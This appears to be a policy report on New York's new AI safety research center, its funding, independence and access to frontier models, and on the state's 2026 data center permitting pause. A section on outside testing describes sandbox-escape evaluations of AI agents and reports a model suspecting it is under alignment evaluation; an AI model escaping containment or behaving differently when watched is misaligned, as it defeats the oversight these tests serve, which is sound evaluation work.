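The research program became more ambitious during 2026. Before the launch, Binghamton University's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Center for AI Responsibility and Research* gave examples of campus work that included detecting AI-generated content, reducing clickbait and building robots to guide people with visual impairments. The November plan concentrates on the most advanced models, and the state will recruit nationally in these areas:

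- The mathematical foundations and limits of AI.
- Formal verification, which means proving that a system meets a written specification.
- The behavior of complex systems that act on their own.
- Hardware security and privacy.
- Interpretability, the study of how models work internally, and alignment, the effort to make their behavior match intended goals.
- AI for scientific research and biosecurity.

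Mathematicians and verification researchers can do much of this work without any company's cooperation. Independence matters most when the center examines a particular company's product. CBS News reported that researchers will check in those tests, among other things, whether people can manipulate a system and whether it can compromise privacy.

### How far $55 million goes

The announced $55 million comes to $137,500 per person a year if spread over five years and 80 people. The announcements do not specify a period, and the figure also assumes that the center spends all of the money on people and that all 80 work there full time. Both of those assumptions are almost certainly wrong.

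Binghamton University assigns the $30 million gift to the center's leaders, researchers and research, and the $25 million from SUNY and the state to a building and equipment. Spread over the same assumed five years, the gift provides $6 million a year, or $75,000 for each of the 80. That could pay for a graduate student or a few months of a professor's time. If the center instead spent the whole $6 million on 20 full-time staff, it would have $300,000 for each, including benefits and research costs.

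The state has also promised operating and capital support beyond the first $25 million, but reports of the launch gave no amount. Every additional $4 million a year would add $50,000 per person.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, had a budget of about £66 million a year in 2025. That is more than ten times the center's $6 million, although the British figure also covers grants, and other universities pay part of the cost of the center's scientists.

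### How outsiders test a frontier model

Morrisett's example of AI agents escaping their sandboxes shows what a test involves. The center has not published its methods, but outside testers generally work like this:

1. They choose a specific question, such as whether an agent will leave its sandbox when leaving would help it finish a task.
2. They arrange access with the developer or buy it as ordinary customers.
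3. They build the test. In this case, they might copy part of a company's network, seal off one area, plant a few weak points in the barrier and set a task that is hard to finish from inside.
4. They try to get the model's best performance by giving it tools, time and repeated attempts. If they skip this step, a model may look safe only because the testers used it badly.
5. They run the test many times, count the escapes and read the records by hand, since a faulty test can look like a faulty model.
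6. They usually show the developer a draft so that it can correct mistakes, and then decide what to publish.

How much testers can conclude depends heavily on the number of runs. If an agent stays inside the sandbox in all of 100 runs, testers can be 95 percent confident only that its true escape rate is below about 3 percent. (At a rate of 3 percent, the chance of seeing no escapes in 100 runs is 0.97 to the 100th power, or just under 5 percent.) A company whose customers start a million agents a day would want a much lower rate.

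As a rule of thumb, if no escapes occur in a series of runs, the upper limit on the escape rate is three divided by the number of runs. To rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000, testers therefore need about 30,000 runs without an escape. If each run cost $5, the test would cost $150,000, twice the yearly operating money for one of the center's 80 researchers. Testers can spend less by testing mainly situations where an escape is more likely, but they then learn less about how often escapes would happen in ordinary use.

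Models can also behave differently when they recognize a test. The UK AI Security Institute (2026) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. If a model behaves well when it suspects a test, testers cannot be sure it will behave as well for customers.

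### What each level of access allows

Testers can learn more about a model if they can look inside it, and they can do more about what they find if they see the model before release. The table separates depth of access from timing because a company may offer early access without letting anyone examine the model closely.

| Access | What testers can do | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
| Public use | Send prompts and run agents through the product that customers use | They often cannot tell whether the model refused a dangerous request or a separate filter blocked it |
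| Deeper access | Turn off safeguards, read the model's full reasoning, retrain the model to bring out hidden abilities, or examine its internal calculations | They may still know little about how the company uses and protects the model |
| Access before release | Run the tests while the company can still fix the model or hold it back | They may have only a few days, and the company may change the model afterward |

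Public access is useful because testers can often find ways around a product's safeguards simply by using it, and customers could run into the same failures. But companies' terms of service often restrict such attempts, so a developer could close the testers' account. Some companies make exceptions for safety researchers, but the company still decides whether to allow the testing.

Developers publish the weights of some models, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Researchers can download these "open-weight" models, remove their safeguards and study them in full without asking anyone. Empire AI's supercomputer would be most valuable for this work. It would add much less to tests of models that OpenAI or Anthropic runs only on its own servers, because more computing power in Buffalo does not give researchers access to the weights. Hochul's boast about the center's computing power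 is therefore partly irrelevant.

### The center needs the companies' consent

New York law does not appear to give the center a right to test any company's private model. The RAISE Act does not require developers to admit outside assessors, so a company could comply with it without dealing with Binghamton. Hochul's office does not appear to have announced an agreement giving the center access to unreleased models.

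DIGIT could try to write a rule forcing companies to hand over models for testing, but such a rule would go well beyond the Act's disclosure duties, and a developer would probably challenge it in court. The licensed examiners proposed in the RAISE Act 2.0 would come closer to having a right of access. The center might seek a license if the bill passed, but its researchers would then be doing official inspections as well as academic work.

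The current Act lets DIGIT share confidential reports with other government bodies. Binghamton may count as one because it belongs to a state university system, but Columbia and Cornell Tech are private. Before asking their researchers for help with a developer's confidential risk summaries, DIGIT would have to determine whether those researchers can read them.

State agencies could also refuse to buy an AI system unless its developer let the center test it first. Developers could still decline to sell to the state, and an agency that badly wanted a product might ask for an exception. But this would let New York bargain for access without waiting for the Legislature to pass the new bill.

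### What a bad result could do

Suppose the center found that a new model could guide a beginner through a dangerous biological procedure. The finding would have no automatic legal effect. If the developer had promised in its framework to withhold a model with that ability, the attorney general could use the center's report as evidence that the developer broke its promise. If the framework set a more lenient limit, the developer might have complied with the law. Without the 2025 bill's release ban, the state could not then use the Act to stop the sale.

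A finding could still start a legal deadline. If the center showed a company that one of its models had already caused a critical safety incident, the company might know enough to be required to report it within 72 hours. Most laboratory results would not start that deadline, because they show what a model could do rather than harm it has done.

Bad publicity may have more effect than the law. A hospital, bank or state agency could cancel a purchase after reading a critical report. The center also plans to provide evidence for public policy, so a series of bad results might persuade legislators to restore some of what they lost in 2025.

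The center's independence depends on whether its researchers are free to publish. American research universities generally refuse contracts that let a sponsor block publication, though many allow a short delay so that the sponsor can remove confidential information. The center does not appear to have published its own policy, so it is unclear whether a researcher could publish without the co-directors' approval, or who would control a report that DIGIT had requested.

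The center would have good reason to withhold some details, because a full account of a biological test could give readers the instructions the model produced. Researchers can usually report that a model failed, and how badly, without including those instructions. A policy written in advance would make it easier to tell a justified omission from a favor to the company.

Outsiders will also find some parts of the center easier to examine than others. New York's public records law covers SUNY campuses but generally does not cover private universities. A reporter could use the law to request Binghamton's correspondence with an AI company, but Columbia could ignore the same request.

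### How other evaluators get in

Several outside evaluators already have better access than the center has announced. Anthropic (2026) said in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, access similar to its own employees'. OpenAI (2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The British government set up what is now the AI Security Institute in 2023, and companies have given it early access under voluntary agreements.

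| Evaluator | Access | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with access like that of employees | Anthropic cannot veto reports but can require narrow redactions |
| Embedded assessors at OpenAI | Each works within an agreed scope | They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |
| UK AI Security Institute | Voluntary agreements, including tests before release | The institute publishes some of its results, and its agreements with companies are largely private |
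| NYCAIRR | No company agreement known | No published policy known |

Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. The comparison fairly describes their daily access, but bank examiners have legal authority, so a bank cannot remove them because it dislikes their questions. An AI company may be able to end a voluntary arrangement or decline to renew it. The terms for METR's six people are not typical even at Anthropic, which gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish.

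OpenAI's agreed scopes create a different problem, because an assessor may do honest work on every question within its scope and still miss the most worrying part of the company. The right to request a delay also matters, because a report published three months after a model's release cannot affect the decision to release it.

The British institute most closely resembles New York's center. It too belongs to a government that wants AI investment. In 2025 the British government signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI on using AI in public services, while its institute was testing their models. Those deals make it important to know who decides what the institute publishes, though they do not show that officials softened any results.

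The center's advantage over these three is its breadth. More than 80 researchers at universities across the state can study questions that a small team inside one company has no time for. They can also compare companies, which is hard for an evaluator with confidential access to only one. But developers who already have evaluators of their choice have less reason to admit a new group whose rules they do not know. The center might do better to begin with public products and open-weight models, then use good early work to ask for more access.

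### Ties to the companies it will test

None of the center's announced funding comes openly from a frontier developer. But Empire AI, which will supply its computing power, has received money from Google's charitable arm, Google.org. Columbia University announced the gift of more than $1 million, which is for a project on AI in higher education led by the City University of New York. Wing welcomed the fact that Empire AI was "attracting additional funding, including from non-profits and industry".

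The gift is small beside Empire AI's $500 million and has nothing to do with safety tests, and there is no good reason to think Google bought a good result with it. But Google is one of the companies whose models the center would be expected to test, and one of the center's leaders has publicly welcomed industry money. Her attitude is normal for a university research chief, whose job includes raising funds, but less comfortable in someone who also has to approve unflattering reports about funders.

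Morrisett's work as dean raises a similar issue. *Greg Morrisett*, a profile from the university rankings company QS, describes him as developing ways to work with companies and early-stage investors and overseeing the campus's entrepreneurial programs. Google also gave Cornell Tech free space in its Manhattan building for the campus's first years. Wing was a corporate vice president at Microsoft Research before she joined Columbia in 2017, which should help her recognize a weak answer from a developer.

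Free access could tie the center to AI companies more than gifts do. If the center runs tests that cost $150,000 each, its researchers will be tempted to ask companies for free credits. A company could then influence the research by supplying credits for some projects and not others, without ever objecting to what the center writes. The center could avoid much of this by paying for routine tests itself and publishing a list of everything it accepts.

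The center will also train graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, many of whom will want to work for the companies they are testing. Hochul's case for growth depends on people like them taking jobs in New York's AI industry. A student with an offer from OpenAI may be reluctant to put her name on a paper criticizing its latest model, even if nobody asks her to hold back. Senior researchers could take responsibility for the findings most critical of a company, and the center could require people to withdraw from a test once they start talking to the company about a job.

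Two days after the launch, the center opened an invitation-only meeting in Binghamton for researchers and "government and industry partners", according to Binghamton University's *Fall Summit*. Testers need to talk to developers, who know things about their models that outsiders don't. Publishing the list of industry guests would show which companies attended.

### The donors and Empire AI

Tom Secunda may not be the only important donor. SUNY credited the $30 million to "a group of donors led by Tom Secunda" and did not name the others. Binghamton University's *Binghamton receives largest academic gift in University history to establish AI center* (2026) presented the whole amount as Secunda's commitment. Until Binghamton or the state names everyone in the group, the public cannot check whether any of them has a large stake in a company the center will test.

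Secunda's business interests look like a fairly small problem. Bloomberg built a language model for finance in 2023, but it used far too little computing power to count as a frontier model under the RAISE Act. Bloomberg is more likely to be a customer of frontier developers than a competitor, and customers benefit from honest tests.

His position as chair of Empire AI's board matters more, because Wing also sits on that board, according to Empire AI's press page. The center's main donor and one of its two leaders therefore help run its most important supplier. If the center needed more computing time or wanted to criticize how Empire AI managed its machines, Wing would have a duty to both organizations.

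This overlap could make things easier, since people who already know each other can arrange computing time quickly. But Empire AI had a long waiting list in August, and other researchers may want to know whether the center gets priority. The board could address this by publishing how it allocates time and having Wing and Secunda recuse themselves from decisions about the center.

Secunda has also tied a gift to state policy before. Binghamton University's campus newspaper, Pipe Dream, reported that he promised the school $5 million if Empire AI passed in the state budget. He made the promise publicly, and universities gained from the policy he wanted, but it shows that a donor can influence what the state builds as well as pay for part of it.

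The center does not appear to have published conflict-of-interest rules, but other rules still apply to its people. State ethics law covers SUNY employees, and New York requires nonprofit corporations to adopt a conflict-of-interest policy, so Empire AI should have one for its directors. Universities must also require researchers on federal health research grants to disclose related financial interests above $5,000.

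Such policies mainly cover a researcher's own shares and consulting fees. They may do little about gifts to an institution, free computing credits or the hope of a future job. They also differ between universities, so two people working on the same test could face different limits. With 80 researchers at many institutions, the center needs one set of rules for everyone who takes part in a test.

### A state that also promotes the industry

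If the state continues to support the center, it will have more influence over it than any donor. Binghamton University said that the center would use temporary quarters while the university pressed the state for money to build a permanent home. SUNY has already attached a harmless condition to its money. As part of the capital funding, Binghamton agreed to adopt branding closer to SUNY's. A university seeking state money could find it awkward to embarrass the governor just before a budget vote.

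The state also hopes the center will bring economic benefits. Binghamton University expects it to attract talent and investment to the region. Empire AI's press page described a panel that Tech:NYC, whose members include frontier developers, helped host. Wing appeared on the panel with Tech:NYC's president and an official from the governor's office. Holding a panel isn't improper, but the people promoting AI in New York and the people who will test it evidently know one another well.

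State officials might press the center for a gentle report on a company about to open a large office in Manhattan. They might also press for a harsh one, since Hochul has gained politically from being seen to stand up to technology companies. The center should therefore be able to publish results that make a model look either safer or less safe than the governor has suggested.

The state can also exert this pressure more subtly through DIGIT's requests, because it can avoid an awkward finding by not requesting the test. The center's researchers could get around that by choosing some tests themselves, which their broad research program seems to allow. They would still need money not tied to a state request, so Secunda's operating gift helps protect their independence from the state.

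The governor appoints 15 of the 18 members of SUNY's board of trustees, with the State Senate's consent, so Binghamton is not very independent of her office. Morrisett and Wing are better protected than a permanent director on Binghamton's payroll would be, because Hochul has no say over their main jobs. Neither SUNY nor Binghamton appears to have announced who will choose the director or how long the term will be. A fixed term that officials could end early only for misconduct or neglect would make it safer for the director to publish a damaging report about a company the governor was trying to attract.

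## Who gains and who pays when data centers come?

The Binghamton center will need AI companies' cooperation to test their models, but New York can delay a large data center on its own. Hochul used that power on 14 July 2026 by signing Executive Order 62.

### What the order pauses

The order applies to any data center that can use at least 50 megawatts of electricity, enough for about 45,000 homes. It requires the state's Department of Environmental Conservation to stop processing "discretionary" permits for these sites, meaning those that depend on officials' judgment rather than a fixed checklist. These can include wetlands, air, water and stormwater permits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026).

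The firm's lawyers stressed that this is not a blanket ban. A developer who needs only local zoning and building permits can go ahead, and so can one whose state application was complete before 14 July. Data centers used mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or certain kinds of research, such as Empire AI's, are exempt. Few developers may be able to proceed with local permits alone, though, because a site this large usually needs many backup generators and often an air permit to run them.

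The pause lasts until the Department of Public Service, which oversees utilities, finishes an environmental impact statement on data centers as a whole. The study will cover energy demand, water, air quality, noise and the effects on disadvantaged communities. Hochul expects it to take about a year, but Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) points out that the order sets no deadline. The state could extend the moratorium by finishing late. The department has firm dates for related work on connecting large customers to the grid: a technical conference by 31 December 2026 and a policy paper by 12 February 2027.

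Developers may also challenge the order in court. Lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine thought the law was unsettled on how far a governor can suspend permits on her own authority, and on whether companies that have spent heavily on a project have a right to finish it.

### How much is waiting to be built

By May 2026, data center developers had asked to connect nearly 12 gigawatts to New York's grid. DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026) notes that more than 8 gigawatts of those requests arrived in 2025. New York uses a little over 30 gigawatts on the hottest summer days, so building every requested project would raise peak demand by more than a third. Developers are unlikely to build them all, because they often request connections in several places and build in only one.

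Hochul has spoken of 30 pending applications. If these are roughly the same projects, they average 400 megawatts each, eight times the order's threshold. Ten more projects of just under 50 megawatts would add less than 500 megawatts, about 4 percent of the total. Most of the demand therefore comes from very large sites, which the order covers.

New York has little of the data center industry to lose. Izaguirre (2026) made that point in *New York, a state without nearly any data centers* on the day of the order. Foley & Lardner counted more than 130 data centers in operation, but the two accounts are compatible if most of them are small.

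### Hochul's change of mind

In May, Hochul ruled out a "flat-out moratorium" and wanted only to make sure that communities benefited if they accepted a data center. She later said the scale of the pending projects had helped persuade her to pause them. That is probably not the full explanation, because the order's figure for grid requests dates from May, when she still opposed a pause.

The politics changed more than the numbers did. The Legislature passed its own moratorium on 4 June, and 46 percent of voters approved of it in a Siena poll that month, according to CNHI's *Hochul leads Blakeman by 20 points in latest statewide poll*. On 10 July, in a release headed "Be Like Mikie!", campaigners urged Hochul to follow New Jersey's governor, Mikie Sherrill, who had just signed three laws to keep data center costs off household bills. The release, readMedia's *Governor Hochul* (2026), quotes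 Liz Moran of the environmental group Earthjustice as saying it was "up to the governor to take action." Hochul signed her order four days later.

An executive order let Hochul respond to a popular complaint on her own terms. A member of her administration called the Legislature's bill complicated and said an order was the fastest way to act while talks continued. At the signing, Hochul said progress shouldn't come with "a higher utility bill" (King, 2026, *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium*). By October the moratorium was in her advertisements and at the center of her campaign against Blakeman.

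### The Legislature's stricter bill

The Responsible Data Center Development Act (S10642/A11560) combines at least four earlier bills by Senator Kristen Gonzalez. Assemblymember Didi Barrett, who chairs the Energy Committee, sponsored it in the Assembly. The Senate passed it 43–17 a few hours after the Assembly did, according to TechInformed's *New York may temporarily freeze new large data centers*.

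| | Executive Order 62 | The Legislature's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Size of site | 50 megawatts or more | 20 megawatts or more |
| Length of pause | Until the state finishes its study | One year |
| Agency in charge of the study | Department of Public Service | Department of Environmental Conservation |
| Projects that can continue | Those with complete state applications before 14 July | Those already under construction when the law takes effect |
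| Power supply | No new requirement | Sites must produce their own power, some of it renewable |
| Electricity and water rates | To be studied | Separate rates for data centers over 20 megawatts |
| Construction labor | Voluntary guidance | Prevailing wages, apprenticeships and American iron and steel, starting at 5 megawatts |
| Local benefits | Voluntary guidance | A compulsory program for new large sites and major expansions |

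The bill's lower threshold has attracted the most attention, but its rules on power, wages and local benefits would matter for longer because they would remain after the pause ended. The order mainly provides time to write such rules, and a developer can avoid it by designing a 49-megawatt site.

Tech:NYC's preference for the order, which Campbell reported, makes sense because the order leaves its members room to argue about the permanent rules.

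Hochul must sign or veto the bill by the end of 2026. She had taken no position by 27 October, and no decision had become public by early December. In November she signed 40 other bills and vetoed 21. *Full list* (Clark, 2026) noted that the vetoes included measures to scrutinize utility companies, but its highlights did not mention data centers. She could veto the data center bill, or sign it and negotiate changes afterward, as she did with the RAISE Act. Either way, she has promised that data centers will have to "bring their own power" or pay more for electricity.

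### Few jobs and large tax breaks

Data centers need many workers during construction and few afterward. Reinvent Albany, a government watchdog group, studied 11 data centers in Rockland County, just north of New York City. Their owners and tenants include JPMorgan Chase and Bloomberg. *NY subsidies for Rockland County data centers top $320M, report says* (Khalifeh, 2026) reports the group's findings that public agencies had provided at least $321 million in tax breaks and cheap power since 2013, and that the sites had created 298 full-time-equivalent jobs. That comes to about 27 jobs per data center and $1.078 million in subsidies per job.

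The group campaigns against corporate subsidies, and these sites were not built to train frontier models. Dividing subsidies by jobs also leaves out the taxes that the companies still pay. But it counts every job as a result of the subsidies. If some of the companies would have built in Rockland anyway, taxpayers paid even more for each job that the subsidies created.

The cost per job can be much higher at an AI-sized site. STAMP is an industrial park in rural Genesee County, between Buffalo and Rochester. The county's development agency proposed a $1.4 billion sales tax exemption for a 500-megawatt data center there, or more than $11 million per job, according to ConstructConnect. Those figures imply at most 127 jobs. At the county's 8 percent sales tax rate, the exemption would cover about $17.5 billion in purchases, presumably mostly computers.

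The exemption would not necessarily cost New York the full $1.4 billion, because the state would never have collected that money if the developer would otherwise build in Ohio. The state loses revenue only if the developer would build in New York without the exemption. Hochul has promised legislation in the 2027 session to end sales tax breaks for data centers, and developers' reactions would give some idea of how often they would build in New York anyway.

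Data centers also bring in less property tax in New York than in some other states. Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centers, collects hundreds of millions of dollars a year by taxing the computers inside them. New York taxes land and buildings but not movable equipment, so a town cannot tax the most valuable part of the project. Local development agencies often reduce the tax on the building too. A New York town's revenue therefore depends heavily on what it can negotiate.

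### Electricity, water and noise

A data center can raise other people's electricity bills in two ways. The utility may have to build power lines and substations for it and spread the cost across all its customers. The data center can also use so much electricity that it pushes up the wholesale price until someone builds new power plants.

Suppose a utility spends $200 million on upgrades for one data center and recovers the money from a million households over 20 years. Ignoring interest, each household pays $10 a year. If the utility charges the data center instead, households pay nothing unless the company leaves early. After five years, for example, $150 million would still have to be recovered. Regulators can guard against that by requiring a deposit or a long contract. With such terms, a data center could even lower other people's bills by helping to pay for the existing grid.

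Cheap public power, by contrast, benefits data center owners. Reinvent Albany found that the Rockland data centers paid $12.88 per megawatt-hour, against $244 for an average household. That comparison overstates the discount, since household rates include the cost of neighborhood wires that large customers barely use. Still, a 50-megawatt site running at full power all year uses 438,000 megawatt-hours, so every $10 off the price per megawatt-hour saves its owner about $4.4 million a year.

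New York has so few large data centers that they cannot explain much of the increase in New Yorkers' bills so far. The case for the moratorium depends on what data centers could cost later. *Data center backlash becomes part of New York's post-election debate* (2026) reports that the Times Union, an Albany newspaper, drew this distinction in its election analysis.

A utility can spread the cost of a power line over a million customers, but a data center's water use and noise affect the smaller group of people who live nearby. Many data centers cool their computers by evaporating water, which can strain a local supply in a dry summer. Systems that recirculate the water need much less of it but usually use more electricity. Cooling fans run day and night, and backup generators add noise and exhaust whenever operators test them.

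### A million dollars per megawatt

Hochul's order also told Empire State Development, the state's economic development agency, to advise towns on what to ask for. The agency published its final guidance on 15 September. It recommends at least $1 million in community investment per megawatt (Ward, 2026, *New York proposes $1 million per megawatt community investment for data centers*). For a 50-megawatt site, that is at least $50 million.

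A town could spend the money on water systems, housing, child care, libraries or fire stations, according to Hodgson Russ' *New York State Issues Data Center Community Investment Framework Policy Outline* (2026). The law firm said the amounts were much higher than host communities usually receive. The New Jersey Economic Development Authority's *Comprehensive Plan on Data Centers* reports that the data center company QTS agreed to pay up to $18 million over 18 to 20 years in Cedar Rapids, Iowa. New York would recommend that much for an 18-megawatt site, which is too small for either version of the moratorium to cover.

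Developers could probably afford the guideline's $1 million per megawatt. The proposed tax exemption at STAMP implies purchases of about $35 million per megawatt, so the payment would add roughly 3 percent. The guideline would bring the surrounding community $500 million, but the exemption would be worth $1.4 billion. If the data center would have come without the tax break, the community could gain a lot while New York taxpayers as a whole lost money.

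Companies don't have to pay any of this because the guidance is voluntary (*New York urges $1 million community investment per data center megawatt*, 2026). A developer who thinks $50 million is too much can try the next town, and a town that has lost its main employer may settle for $10 million. *New York State recommends demanding AI data centers pay $1 million* (Morales, 2026) gives a total of more than $9 billion for New York towns, which is therefore best read as an upper estimate. The guidance also advises towns to plan for maintenance costs and the possibility that a company abandons its site.

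Even a large payment may not go to the people a data center harms. In *Recommendations for ESD's Community Investment Framework for Governor's Data Center Moratorium* (2026), its comments on the draft, the watchdog group Reinvent Albany asked for community-wide investment instead of "Goodies to Buy Off Individual Residents". A check for each household might win a vote without reducing the noise from the data center's fans.

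Some business groups accept conditions but object to the pause. CenterState CEO, which represents employers around Syracuse, asked for an "explicit, enforceable" framework in *NY Doesn't Need a Moratorium to Say No to Data Centers*. It pointed to the environmental and community terms New York had already negotiated with chipmakers. It disagrees with Hochul mostly about whether projects should wait while the state writes the rules.

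### The dispute in Lansing

Lansing is a town of about 11,500 people on Cayuga Lake, in the Finger Lakes region. TeraWulf, a company that began by mining Bitcoin and now builds computing sites for AI, wants to build a data center of up to 400 megawatts at a former coal plant there. The state's guideline works out to $400 million for a site that size, or nearly $35,000 per resident, though TeraWulf is not known to have offered anything close to that.

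The project has clear appeal because the coal plant was once the county's largest taxpayer, and the site already has heavy power lines and an industrial past. Residents worry about noise, demands on the grid and the effect on the lake. According to *Pressure builds on Hochul to sign broader data center bill* (2026), about 200 people gathered at a nature area in Lansing around the end of August to ask Hochul to sign the Legislature's bill. By early November the town was moving toward its own ban, and TeraWulf had taken the town to court over records requests.

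Lansing's experience supports the argument that towns can refuse data centers without a statewide moratorium. It also suggests why residents might still want one, since a small town has to pay its own lawyers when a company sues. The state's order would bring only a temporary pause, which ends with the study. A local ban could last longer if it survives in court.

### What voters thought

New Yorkers mostly supported the moratorium and did not want a large data center nearby, but few said the issue would decide their vote.

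| Poll | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Siena, August 2026 | 811 likely voters | 52 percent called the moratorium the right move, 25 percent the wrong one |
| Siena, 11–17 September 2026 | 1,144 likely voters, margin of error 3.9 points | 63 percent opposed a new large data center in their area after the moratorium, 25 percent supported one |
| Quinnipiac, October 2026 | Likely voters | 2 percent named AI data centers as their most important issue |

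The August sample comes from FOX 5 NY's *Hochul's lead over Blakeman drops from 20 to 10 points*, and the September dates and margin come from Siena Research Institute's *The Siena Poll* (2026).

In the Quinnipiac poll, 22 percent of voters chose the economy and 19 percent the cost of living. Some of them may have been thinking about electricity bills, so the 2 percent could understate the effect of data centers. After the election, Republican consultant Dan Kranz argued that Hochul had used the restrictions to answer attacks over affordability. Vincent Casale, also a Republican consultant, instead credited the national mood and did not think data centers had materially changed the governor's race.

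The polls fit Casale's view somewhat better. Even if everyone in the 2 percent voted for Hochul because of data centers and would otherwise have chosen Blakeman, that would explain only 4 points of her 9-point lead in September (50–41). Her lead in Siena's polls had also fallen from 20 points in June to 10 in August, even though she announced the moratorium in between. The August figures covered only likely voters, which may account for part of the drop. The moratorium may have kept the drop from being larger, but the polls show no sign of a surge.

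Candidates elsewhere also seem to have decided that opposing data centers is politically safe. A Pew analysis found opposition in 57 percent of the October political ads on Facebook and Instagram that mentioned data centers, and clear support in only 3 percent. With 63 percent of New York voters against having a data center nearby, Hochul has little political reason to hurry the study.

### Offices and computing sites

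AI companies need offices where skilled people want to live, but their data centers need land, cheap power and a quick grid connection. Engineers in Manhattan can train a model on computers in Texas about as easily as on computers in Buffalo.

New York's record suggests that the two decisions are mostly separate. The metropolitan area's tech workforce passed the Bay Area's in 2025, though the state has hardly any large data centers. Tech:NYC's calm response to the order also supports this view. This evidence is indirect, and the order is less than five months old, but no AI company is known to have closed or canceled a New York office because of it.

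The separation isn't complete, because some services, such as automated trading and live voice systems, work better with computers close to their users. Those sites can be fairly small, so the Legislature's 20-megawatt threshold would be more likely to cover them than Hochul's 50-megawatt one. A company might also take the pause as a sign of how New York will treat it in other matters, as the Long Island Association warned, though that effect would be hard to detect.

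New York is therefore more likely to lose construction work and local revenue from the pause than to lose AI companies. Those losses would fall mainly upstate, where developers can find land and power, while most of the new AI offices are in New York City. More OpenAI office space in Manhattan does very little for a builder in Genesee County who loses two years of work on a data center.
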